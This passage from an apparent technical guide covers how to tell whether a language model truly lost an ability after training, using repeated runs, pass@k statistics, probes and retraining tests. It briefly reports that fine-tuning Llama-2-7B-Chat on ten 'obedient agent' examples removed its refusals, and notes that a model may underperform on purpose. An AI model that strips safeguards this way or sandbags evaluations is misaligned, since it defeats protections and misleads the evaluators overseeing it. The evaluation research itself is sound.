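Reading a random sample of the lost items takes little effort and can reveal correct answers that the marking rule missed. In the running example, an evaluator might read the later checkpoint's replies to 50 of the 150 lost items and find that 20 contain the right answer in an unexpected form. That suggests about 60 such replies among the 150, though the true number could be between about 40 and 80. With an improved marking rule, about 60 items would move from lost to kept, leaving about 90 losses.

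This has to happen before the correction for guessing, which applies to the repaired table. If the new rule changes nothing else, 150 items are still wrong both times, so the estimate of chance losses is still 50. That leaves only 40 real losses out of the original 150. The evaluator should check the earlier checkpoint's failures in the same way.

### Running the earlier checkpoint twice

The evaluator can run the earlier checkpoint twice on the frozen evaluation set, with the same settings but different random seeds, instead of relying on assumptions about guessing. The evaluator uses the first run to select the items that the model seems able to answer, and the second run as the baseline for those items. The evaluator then compares the later checkpoint's results on those items with the baseline.

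In the running example, the first run selects 800 items. The know-or-guess model predicts these results:

| Test of the 800 selected items | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint, second run | 750 | 50 |
| Later checkpoint | 650 | 150 |

On its second run, the earlier checkpoint fails 50 of the items it got right on the first, so only the other 100 failures count against post-training. This agrees with the earlier calculation, without requiring the evaluator to know the number of options or assume that the model chose evenly among them. The method therefore also works for written answers, where a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. McNemar's test applies to the 800 items as before, with the second run in place of the first. The comparison slightly understates the loss if training taught the model some items that it had only guessed in the first run.

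The extra run is most useful when the model samples its answers with some randomness. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable token, so repeat runs differ mainly because of rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. Kübler and colleagues repeated an identical test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at temperature zero, and 1.31% of the items changed between right and wrong. Switching to different software, a different type of processor or a single processor changed between 2.4% and 2.8% of the items. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, about 20% of the results changed from run to run at a temperature of 0.3.

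An evaluator who repeats a test at temperature zero could easily mistake stable guesses for knowledge. If a model gives option B a probability of 26% and option C 25%, it will choose B every time. A little more training on any subject can reverse that order, and if B was correct, the item will count as lost. Repeating the test on both checkpoints at a moderate temperature helps reveal these near-ties, because the answer can change between runs.

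The study by Harmon and colleagues contains an unplanned example of this background noise. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning left INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, largely unchanged. Even so, after the correction for guessing, it lost 1.3% of the items and gained 1.4%. Losses of that size in a similar model would be weak evidence of forgetting.

The researchers also checked their figures against a stricter measure, which counted an item only if two runs of the same checkpoint agreed on it, both before and after training. Under the know-or-guess model with four options, this would remove about four-fifths of the chance losses, because a model rarely guesses the same item right twice. The two measures were highly correlated across the parts of the benchmarks. This supports the study's ranking of where forgetting was worst more than it supports the size of the figures,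 since two measures can rise and fall together while one is consistently too high.

Repeated runs can also show which items to keep in a test, but the best choice depends on the test's purpose. Kübler and colleagues ran the Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3, and 5,604 of the 12,032 items had the same result every time. They recommend dropping such items when checking for damage from compression, because more than 85% of the changes caused by two kinds of compression were in the remaining items. An evaluator looking for lost abilities should instead keep the items that the earlier checkpoint got right all ten times, because those correct answers are much less likely to have been lucky guesses.

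## Using repeated attempts when one answer is not enough

A model that samples its answers with some randomness can fail a question it is able to answer. If it solves a problem on 40% of attempts, it will probably fail if tested only once. An evaluator who concludes from one failure that the ability is missing will often be mistaken, especially with hard problems that a model may solve only once in 50 attempts.

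Researchers therefore sample many answers to each item and report pass@k, the share of items on which at least one of *k* answers is correct. If each independent attempt at an item succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that answers correctly 2% of the time has a 2% chance of at least one correct answer in one attempt, 15% in eight and 99.4% in 256. This chance is called pass@k, where *k* is the number of attempts. An evaluator who has sampled *N* answers can estimate pass@k for any smaller *k* by calculating the chance that *k* answers picked at random from the *N* include a correct one. With one correct answer among 256, for example, pass@128 is estimated at 50%.

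The measure works badly when answers are easy to guess. A model guessing at random among four options has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 attempts. Even on AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a random guesser has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model fails an item *n* times in a row. If its success rate is *p*, the chance of that is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound *u* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

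(1 − *u*)^*n* = 0.05, so *u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation holds for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

A single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Even 1,024 failures are compatible with a success rate of 0.29%, and a model with that rate would have a 95% chance of solving the item at least once in another 1,024 attempts. The 0.29% bound applies to each item separately. If a model solved each of 500 test items at that rate, it would still fail all 1,024 attempts on about 25 of them.

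No number of failures brings the bound down to zero, and the true rate is rarely zero either. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* that a language model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so it could eventually produce any of them. They count a question as within a model's reach only if the success rate exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. An ability is therefore only missing relative to a number of attempts. Somebody can check the claim that a model gave no correct answer in 1,024 attempts, but not the claim that it cannot solve the question.

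The length limit also matters, because pass@k comes out too low when the limit cuts off long answers (*POPE*, 2026). In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 reasoning models with their starting models from before reinforcement learning. On problems where the trained models had the advantage at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80% on those problems. Many of their failures at the shorter limit had been unfinished answers.

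### How accuracy can rise while pass@k falls

Training can make a model more accurate on average and still reduce the number of problems it can solve. The table shows the success rates of an imaginary model on two problems.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average on one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | both |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | A only |

Kim and colleagues explain how reinforcement learning could have this effect. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, often eight, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, the problem doesn't affect that training step. This happens 85% of the time for a problem the model solves 2% of the time, so easier problems mostly determine how the weights change, and a rare solution to a hard problem may become rarer. In *What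 Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four training methods produced no improvement on a task that the starting model never solved. When the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time, every method tested could teach it the task.

Chance alone could easily explain the direct evidence that rare solutions disappear after training. Kim and colleagues sampled 256 answers per question from a small model before and after training it. Of the questions with one to four correct answers before training, 16.7% had none afterward. But if the model's success rate on a question stayed at 1 in 256, there would still be a 37% chance of getting no correct answers in the next 256 attempts. At a rate of 4 in 256, the chance would be 2%.

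In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) proves that the loss is unavoidable under certain assumptions. The model chooses among several strategies with fixed success rates, and training changes only how often it uses each. If each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can, using one more means using another less, so any gain in average accuracy lowers the success rate on at least one problem. The theorem doesn't hold if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. It also assumes that the model can't discover or improve a strategy, which rules out most of what people mean by a new ability, so it can't show whether real training adds any.

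### The evidence that reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began the dispute by comparing pass@k curves for models before and after reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. The mathematics tests used base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

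To rule out lucky guesses on the school mathematics set GSM8K, the researchers read every solution that reached a correct answer on the hardest problems each model solved, those with success rates below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers also tested the base models without worked examples. Leaving these out would normally lower a base model's score, so it can't explain the base model's lead.

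Two pass@k curves can also cross because of sampling noise, so *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) treats a visible crossing as the weakest evidence. The strongest evidence is a gain at small *k* and a loss at larger *k* that both exceed a margin of error calculated for the whole curve. Even a real crossing reflects only totals, so it doesn't show which problems a model can no longer solve or whether it can solve any new ones.

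Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared the models question by question. They counted a question as solved if at least one answer was correct, and allowed between 256 and 8,192 attempts in their main comparisons, depending on the models and the test. The results for ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had gone through unusually long reinforcement learning, were as follows.

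| | Solved after | Not solved after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved before | 2,388 | 175 | 2,563 |
| Not solved before | 48 | 793 | 841 |
| Total | 2,436 | 968 | 3,404 |

The trained model still solved 93% of the questions that the starting model had solved. It lost 175 questions and gained 48. McNemar's test gives (175 − 48)² / (175 + 48) ≈ 72, far above the 3.84 threshold at the usual 5% level, so the net loss is not due to sampling luck.

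Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains in all eight of their main comparisons, but three of the differences are too small for McNemar's test to distinguish from chance (104 losses to 83 gains, 23 to 16, and 4 to 3). The support for a narrowing comes from the other five comparisons.

One task, called leg_counting, shows how the lead can change hands.

| Attempts | Starting model | Trained model |
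|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 28% |
| 8 | 14% | 30% |
| 128 | 30% | 30% |
| 256 | 32% | 30% |
| 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

The trained model solved nothing new after its second attempt, while the starting model kept finding solutions. The published figures are nearly all multiples of 2%, which suggests the test had about 50 questions, so the final gap is probably about five questions. On a hard version of a graph-colouring task, however, training raised success on one attempt from 12% to 96% without reducing coverage, since both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts.

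### Problems that became solvable

A model can solve fewer problems in total after training and still solve some new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that the limit of a model's ability has moved if it can now solve problems that it could not solve before with the same large number of attempts. In June 2026, Chen, Zheng and colleagues reported a test of this kind in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*.

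The researchers started from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and sampled 256 answers to each of 976 problems from three sets they did not train on. The base model solved 711 problems at least once and failed the other 265 every time. They kept that list of 265 fixed, trained the model for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), and sampled another 256 answers per problem at six checkpoints.

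After two epochs, the model solved 70 of the 265 problems at least once. After 20 epochs, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve. The table counts the trained model's correct answers for gains and the base model's correct answers for losses.

| Correct answers out of 256 | Gained at epoch 2 | Gained at epoch 20 | Lost at epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
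| At least one | 70 | 38 | 152 |
| At least two | 27 | 17 | 91 |
| At least five | 3 | 3 | 32 |

Chen, Zheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does add abilities, but that too much training on problems the model can already solve removes others. They tested this explanation by training only on problems where all eight of the model's practice answers were wrong. Their method can learn from such problems because it makes wrong answers less likely even when there is no correct one to reward. After this training, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on two of the harder test sets.

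They then developed a less strict version that favours unsolved problems but also uses others. On OlympiadBench, it raised accuracy on one attempt from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 at 78.5%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 to 68.7%. Each method had only one training run, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, the result suggests that the narrowing depends on how developers use reinforcement learning, and that they can raise accuracy without causing it.

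Wu and colleagues also found that the training method matters. They trained copies of the same base model on the same dataset, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the supervised model solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six mathematics sets, while the reinforcement learning model solved fewer than the base model on four of them.

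### Gains and losses that are only luck

Both sides count an item as solved after a single correct answer, so both can mistake luck for a change in ability. Take an item with a success rate of 0.1% that training leaves unchanged, and suppose each model tries it 256 times. Each has a 1 − 0.999^256 = 22.6% chance of solving it at least once and a 77.4% chance of failing every time. The item appears lost if only the starting model solves it, which happens with probability

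0.226 × 0.774 = 17.5%.

An item appears gained if only the trained model solves it, and lost if only the original model does. Each outcome has a probability of 17.5%, so 35% of such items would seem to have changed when nothing had.

More attempts don't remove this problem. They shift it to items with lower success rates, as the next table shows.

| Unchanged success rate | Chance of a false loss, 256 attempts each | Chance of a false loss, 8,192 attempts each |
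|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 24.6% |
| 0.1% | 17.5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.3% | 24.9% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 7.0% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

The chance of a false gain is the same in every case. It peaks at 25% when the model has an even chance of solving the item within the attempts allowed.

Luck could account for many of the gains in the June 2026 study. If all 265 unsolved problems had an unchanged success rate of 0.1%, the model would be expected to solve 60 of them in 256 more attempts at each, close to the 70 it solved after two epochs. The true rates are unknown, and some are surely lower, so this only shows that 70 gains need not mean 70 new abilities. The study also reports that 134 of the 265 problems were solved at one or more of the six checkpoints. This is even weaker evidence of new abilities, because a problem with an unchanged 0.1% success rate would be solved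 at least once across the six checkpoints 78% of the time.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues examined the role of luck in their own results. If the success rate has not changed, each correct answer is equally likely to fall in the earlier or the later batch of 256. The chance that every correct answer falls in the later batch is 50% when there is one, about 25% when there are two, and about 3% when there are five. Of the 70 gains at epoch 2, 43 rested on one correct answer and three on five or more.

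Even those three problems are not conclusive, because the researchers found them by searching through hundreds. If a problem's success rate did not change, its chance of going from no correct answers to at least five is at most about 0.9%, reached when the rate is about 3 in 256. Luck would produce three such problems on average only if more than 300 had rates close to that. That many seems unlikely, but one or two of the three could easily be luck.

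The evidence that these models lost the ability to solve some problems within the attempts allowed is stronger than the evidence that they gained the ability to solve others. In an unchanged model, false losses and false gains should be about equally common, so the number of gains is a rough estimate of how many losses are luck. At epoch 20 there were 38 gains and 152 losses, which leaves an excess of 114 losses even if every gain was luck. The same subtraction leaves 127 of the 175 losses that Wu and colleagues counted.

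### What fresh samples would settle

The direct way to check an apparent gain is to give the starting model more attempts at the same problem. Yang did this with 121 physics problems. For each one, a trained model had solved the problem at least once in eight attempts, while its starting model had completed all eight answers and got them all wrong. With 56 more attempts per problem, the starting models solved 87 of the 121.

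Yang then generated new answers from both models for the remaining 34 problems. In 22 cases the apparent gain did not hold up, and in nine the two models' answers differed only in form. That left three real gains. Yang also read the existing answers to 23 other problems and judged two of those gains real, for a total of five out of 144.

Eight attempts were bound to produce many false gains, since a model that fails all eight could still have a success rate of 31%. Yang's comparison in the opposite direction shows how common these false gains were. With eight attempts and a limit of about 16,000 tokens, only the trained model solved the problem in 128 cases, while only the starting model solved it in 153.

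Nobody has reported such a check for the 70 problems gained at epoch 2 in the June 2026 study. A success rate of 0.1% would produce at least one correct answer in 3,000 attempts 95% of the time, so the check would take about 210,000 new answers from the base model. The epoch-2 checkpoint needs fresh samples too, because the researchers singled out these problems for its success on them. For each problem, the new results could point to one of three conclusions:

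- If both models succeed at about the same low rate, the gain was luck.
- If the base model succeeds 3 times in 3,000 and the trained one 60 times, training made the solution about 20 times as likely, but the ability was not missing.
- If the base model fails all 3,000 times and the trained one succeeds 60 times, training added an ability that was missing at 3,000 attempts.

Apparent losses need the same check with the models' roles reversed. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds them mainly among problems the base model rarely solves, which is also where chance is most likely to produce a misleading result.

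Fresh samples can measure how much a success rate changed, but part of the dispute is about whether to call that change a new ability. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 2%. With 256 attempts, the starting model will almost always fail and the trained model will almost always succeed, so the ability looks new. With 100,000 attempts, the starting model will almost certainly succeed too, so training seems only to have made an existing ability more reliable. An evaluator should therefore choose the number of attempts before seeing results, based on how many a user could realistically make, and report it with every claim that an ability is missing or lost.

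## Testing whether a lost ability is erased or only hard to reach

A fair baseline can show that the earlier model had an ability, and repeated tests can show that the later model fails, but these results don't show whether the ability is hidden or erased. The difference affects the repair, because a few examples may bring back a hidden ability, while the developer has to teach an erased one again.

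Four kinds of test can help. It makes sense to start with tests that don't change the model, because the more an evaluator changes it, the less they can learn about the original.

| Test | What changes | If the ability appears | If it does not appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other prompts | the input | the model still has it | these prompts did not bring it out |
| More samples | the number of attempts | the model can still produce it, unless it guessed | its success rate is probably below some limit |
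| A simple classifier that reads the model's internal states | nothing in the model, but the classifier needs training | the states contain the information, though the model may be unable to use it | this classifier cannot find the information in these states |
| Brief retraining on some old items and testing on others | the weights | the model had stored it, unless the retraining taught it | this retraining did not bring it back |

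### Other prompts and more samples

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that retraining a model effectively produces a new one, while changing the prompt tests the same model. In its experiments on deliberate unlearning, prompts that emphasised key words recovered about twice as much as repeated sampling.

Taking more samples also produces more lucky guesses, so the evaluator should take the same number of samples per item on items the earlier model never got right, and count how many of those the later model now answers correctly.

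Prompting can fail to bring back an ability even when the model has kept much of what it learned. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial language in which every symbol had several interchangeable written forms. They then trained the models further on text that used only half of these forms, and the models soon stopped writing the others. When the prompt was the first half of a sequence and contained the dropped forms, the models still completed the sequence almost entirely in the remaining ones.

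Most of the completions fitted the beginnings, so the models could still interpret forms they no longer wrote. Without this evidence, an evaluator might have concluded that those forms were erased.

### Reading the internal states

Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called an internal state, for every token the model processes. An evaluator can record these states for many old items and train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the right answers from them. The model's weights stay fixed.

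Kim and Choi (2026), in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, used such probes on Llama-3.2-1B, which had learned a series of tasks about relations in sentences, such as a person's city of birth. Their training method protects earlier tasks. When they disabled or corrupted this protection during a later task, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 80 to 82 points, but a newly trained probe could still tell the earlier relations apart nearly as well as in the protected model.

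A probe trained on the protected model's states did not work on the unprotected model. The information had evidently survived in a changed form that the model's own output layer could not use. An evaluator who trains a probe on the earlier checkpoint and applies it unchanged to the later one could therefore mistake this change for erasure.

A high probe score also needs to be compared with the score for a model that never had the ability. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examined image classifiers that were made to unlearn one of ten classes. Several never or almost never identified that class correctly afterwards, but probes recovered it in 70% to 83% of cases. For another model the figure was 46%, far above the 10% expected from guessing but close to the figure for a model retrained without the class. Evidently, what a network learns from other images can help a probe recognise a class the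 network has never seen.

A probe trained on a model's internal states may even score higher than the original model did. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) describes an image model whose accuracy on an old task had fallen from 54.8% to zero. Training a new final layer brought it back to 41.5%, and classifiers trained on two of the early layers reached 66.9% and 66.2%. These results measure how much newly trained layers or classifiers can do with the model's internal states, which may be more than the model itself could ever do with them.

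Part of an ability can be hidden while another part is gone. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), a linear adjustment of the later model's internal states restored most of the performance on an old task, but restored all of it under only one of the training methods. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) calls a loss in the outputs shallow forgetting and a loss in the internal states deep forgetting. With even a little replay of old examples, pretrained models in that study showed almost no deep forgetting.

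### Retraining on half of the old facts

Retraining can show that a model can still use what it stored, as long as the training examples don't give away the test answers. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, met this condition by using invented people. Each had a name, birthday, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. A computer picked every detail at random except the employer's city, which depended on the employer, so one person's biography revealed nothing about another's.

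The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a new model from scratch on short biographies of 100,000 people.
2. Teach it to answer questions about people it already knows.
3. Train it on questions and answers about 20,000 new people.
4. Copy the model at many points along the way, train each copy once through half of the old questions, and test it on the other half.

| Training on the new people | Old questions, tested directly | Old questions, after retraining on the other half |
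|---|---|---|
| At the start | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| After 150 steps | about 10% | nearly 100% |
| At the end, after 62,500 steps | about 20% | 96% |

The direct scores are not comparable with the recovered scores, because they measure only the first token of each answer, while the recovered scores require the whole answer to be right. When the whole answer had to be right, the final model scored 11% before retraining and 96% after.

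Guessing can't explain the recovery, since it would give the right field of study only once in 100 tries and the right birth city once in 200. The retraining could have taught the model which city each employer is in, but the model still needed stored information about where each person worked. Almost all the old facts must therefore have been in the weights throughout. The remaining 4% may have been erased or may just need more retraining.

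Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They argue that the model kept its knowledge but lost its task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. The first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as the original question training had, which suggests that these steps were undoing that training. When the researchers kept the lowest layers fixed while the model learned about the new people, it scored 44% on the old questions afterward instead of 11%.

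A similar pattern appeared in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on ten examples that recast the model as an obedient agent cut its rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to zero, and training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of a stored ability than the biographies are, because ten refusals might teach a general habit of refusing, while ten people's birthdays can't teach the model anyone else's.

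### How new facts can hide old ones

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) investigated what hides the old facts. They also used invented people, but randomly split the possible answers to each question in half. The 2,000 people in group A had answers from the first half, and the 2,000 in group B from the second. After a model had learned the facts about both groups, the researchers trained it only on 500 new people.

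When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly and steadily. When the new answers all came from the second half, recall of group B stayed mostly intact, but recall of group A collapsed to 12%. Recall of group A then partly recovered, although no one from that group reappeared in training, before slowly declining again.

Even at the lowest point, the model ranked the correct answer first among the answers in the first half for 86% of group A's facts. An evaluator who compared only those answers would have found most of the facts that seemed lost.

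Palit and colleagues explain the collapse and recovery with a small network that links questions to answers. The process has five steps:

1. Questions of the same type, such as "The hometown of [name] is", produce similar internal states. Each state has a part shared with the other questions and a part that belongs to the individual fact.
2. Each new fact corrects the weights, and the correction also moves the states of similar old questions. The corrections that suit only one new fact largely cancel out. The correction they have in common, towards the second half of the answers, adds up and pushes all the old states in one direction.
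3. Answers from the second half now beat group A's correct answers. The old states have moved together, so the differences between them, which identify the individual facts, are mostly intact.
4. The network normalizes each state, which means that it rescales the state to a fixed length. A larger shared push therefore leaves less room for the individual part. This helps at first, because the individual parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, the push drowns out useful information, so further training withdraws it and the old answers return.
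5. Each new fact also makes small changes of its own to the old states. Nothing reverses these changes, so they accumulate and slowly erode the old facts for good.

One equation describes the growth and withdrawal of the push. Let *p* be the size of the push and *q* the size of a state's individual part. *P* measures how far the shared direction favours the new facts' correct answers over the network's current predictions, and *Q* measures the same for their individual parts. With *α* for how much the questions have in common and *n* for the number of values in a state,

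rate of change of *p* = *α*√*n* · *q*(*qP* − *pQ*) / (*p*² + *q*²)^(3/2).

Everything outside the first bracket is positive, so the sign of *qP* − *pQ* determines whether the push grows or shrinks. At the start, the push helps the new facts (*P* is positive) while their individual parts are misleading (*Q* is negative), so the push grows. *P* soon falls to about zero, because the push can move predictions to the correct half but not to the correct answer within it. The push then grows only while *Q* is negative, and shrinks once the individual parts favour the correct answers.

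When the new facts are fully learned, *P* and *Q* both approach zero and the push stops shrinking at whatever size it has reached, which is one reason the recovery is incomplete. Without normalization, the rate of change is just *αP*, so no term reduces the push, and in simulations the old facts never returned.

### Removing the push

If a shared shift in answer scores causes the collapse, removing it should bring the old facts back. The researchers tested this in a transformer, the design behind most language models. For each type of question, they calculated the average change in each possible answer's score across group A, then subtracted it from the scores for each person. In a version with the usual feed-forward layers, this raised recall at its lowest point from 53% to 99%. The correction was the same for all 2,000 people, so it could not have supplied any one person's hometown, and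 that information must still have been in the later model.

The researchers also tested OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on real text. They tracked its recall of 422 real-world facts, which started at 87%, while it learned one of two kinds of new facts. One kind described invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages. The other linked real products to their manufacturers.

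In a pretrained model the old questions vary too much for a single average to work, so the researchers edited the weights instead. They took the change in each weight matrix since the start of the training and removed its strongest direction, which accounted for about 15% of the change by squared size.

| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
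| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% |

Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. But an edit that undoes part of the training also moves the weights back towards the original model, which could already recall the old facts. To test whether the edit did only this, Palit and colleagues compared edited and unedited models that had learned the same number of new facts. When both recalled 34% of the new product facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%. The edit therefore did more than return the model to an earlier point in its training.

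The old facts partly came back by themselves when the new facts were about invented people, but not when they were about products. This may be because a product's name often hints at the type of company that makes it, so the shared direction remains useful and training doesn't remove the push. This explanation is less certain than the effect of the edit, because the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

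### When to test

An ability can look lost or intact depending on when in a training run it is tested. In the transformer with feed-forward layers, recall of group A fell to 53% after 30 steps, recovered to 93%, and later declined to 75%. An evaluator who tested only at step 30 would greatly overestimate the permanent damage, while one who tested only at the 93% peak would miss both the early drop and the later decline.

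The number of steps doesn't reliably predict when the collapse will end. In the version without feed-forward layers, changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. With fewer new people to learn about, the lowest point came after the model had learned a larger share of the new facts. The evaluator should therefore record progress on the new material along with the old scores, and test several checkpoints.

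An ability can also pass from hidden to erased while its test score stays at zero. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million parameters on mixed English and French text, then on English alone. Well before step 100 of the English-only training, the model had stopped writing French, so a test of whether it wrote French would have given the same result at step 100 and step 1,000. When they resumed the mixed training from step 100, its French returned almost immediately. From step 1,000, relearning French took nearly as long as it took a model that had only seen English.

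Their experiments with the artificial language suggest why the internal loss comes later. The model stops producing old forms quickly because many updates push in the same direction. The information in its internal states fades more slowly because the fading comes from random variation between batches of examples, which partly cancels out. The time until the model stopped producing the old forms was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until it lost the information behind them was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. At a third of the learning rate, the first change would take three times as long and the second nine times as long. An ability that disappears early in training at a low learning rate is therefore more likely to be hidden than one that has been missing for a long time.

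### What the tests cannot settle

Failure to recover an ability doesn't prove that it was erased. In the artificial language, the time needed to relearn the dropped forms began to rise while probes could still read the internal states almost perfectly. Long training had made the dropped forms steadily less probable, so reversing this took more steps. A fixed amount of retraining could bring back the forms early in the run but fail later, even though the information was still there.

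A model that recovers a lost ability may have learned it anew. For facts, an evaluator with a baseline can check this by including facts that the earlier model never knew. Suppose the later model has lost 200 facts and there are another 200 that neither model knew. The evaluator retrains a copy of the later model on half of each group and tests it on the rest. If the copy gets 80 of the 100 lost facts right but only 5 of the 100 unknown ones, new learning and guessing explain little of the recovery, and about 79 of the lost facts were probably still stored. The other 21 may be erased or harder to reach. Facts the model never knew may also be harder in general, so the two groups should be as similar as possible in subject and number of plausible answers.

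Retraining a model on some of the lost material and testing it on the rest doesn't work well for skills, because practice on some problems can teach the method for the others. The evaluator instead needs a control model that was never trained on the skill. Retraining on unrelated material avoids the problem in some cases, since it can't teach the old content. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that knowledge researchers had deliberately removed from small networks could come back this way.

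A model may also underperform on purpose, and then its failures reveal little about what it can do. So "erased", like "missing", only has meaning relative to specific tests. Anyone who calls an ability erased has to say which layers the probe read and how much retraining the evaluator tried.

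## Comparing relearning speed when no earlier score exists

Recovery tests are easiest to interpret when a baseline shows that the model once had the ability. Often there is no baseline, because nobody tested the earlier model for it and that model's weights are private or gone. The evaluator can then look for other evidence about the earlier model or, if there is none, measure how quickly the current model learns the ability. If it learns much faster than a similar model that never had the ability, it probably learned the ability in earlier training.

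### What may still exist

An older checkpoint is the most useful thing to find. Many developers start from another company's open model, which may still be available to download even if the developer kept no copy. The checkpoint has to be one that the model under study was trained from, not just an older model from the same family.

The earlier model's answers to individual items may also be available, for example in a test log or a paper's appendix. Suppose a log shows that the earlier model correctly translated 30 of 40 Latin sentences, and the later model gets only four right under the same settings. This is good evidence of a loss, because lucky guesses are rare in translation. Answers that users chose to publish are weaker evidence, because people tend to share striking successes and may have tried several times to get one. The later model should therefore get several attempts too.

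Training records can show whether the model had a chance to learn the ability. If the training text contained no Latin, the model probably never learned to translate it. If the text contained a lot of Latin, the model may have learned, but a small model can learn little even from a lot of text. Some logs also record how well the model predicted text from each source. If its predictions of Latin improved during pretraining and worsened during post-training, it lost some of its ability with Latin, though not necessarily the ability to translate.

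### Savings from relearning

The idea of measuring memory by relearning comes from the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. In experiments he described in *Memory* (1885), he learned series of 13 nonsense syllables by heart and relearned them later. Relearning took about a third less time than the original learning after one day, and about a fifth less after a month. Murre and Dros found similar results in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (2015), after one of them spent 70 hours learning and relearning such lists.

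The measure is called savings. If *L* is the time or number of repetitions needed at first and *L*ₜ the amount needed later,

savings = (*L* − *L*ₜ) / *L*.

A list that took 25 repetitions at first and 20 the next day gives savings of 5/25, or 20%.

This version requires a record of how the model first learned the task. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) includes such records for models that control robots. A pretrained model regained its best success rate on old tasks in fewer than 10% of the original training steps, which means savings of more than 90%. A model without pretraining often needed about as many steps as before, or more.

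Comparing a learner with its own past has another weakness, because general practice also speeds up learning. People get better at memorising nonsense syllables with practice, so Ebbinghaus practised for a long time before he began his experiments. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) reports a similar effect in image networks trained on a series of tasks, where earlier tasks increasingly help the networks learn later ones. A network might therefore learn a task faster the second time partly because of what it learned in between.

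In another experiment, Ebbinghaus compared his relearning time with the time he needed to learn similar new material. He read six series of 16 syllables a set number of times, and the next day measured how long he took to learn them by heart. Learning six new series took him 1,270 seconds on average. *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2022) reprints his times, from which the savings can be calculated.

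| Readings the day before | Seconds to learn the six series | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,270 | – |
| 8 | 1,167 | 8% |
| 16 | 1,078 | 15% |
| 32 | 863 | 32% |
| 64 | 454 | 64% |

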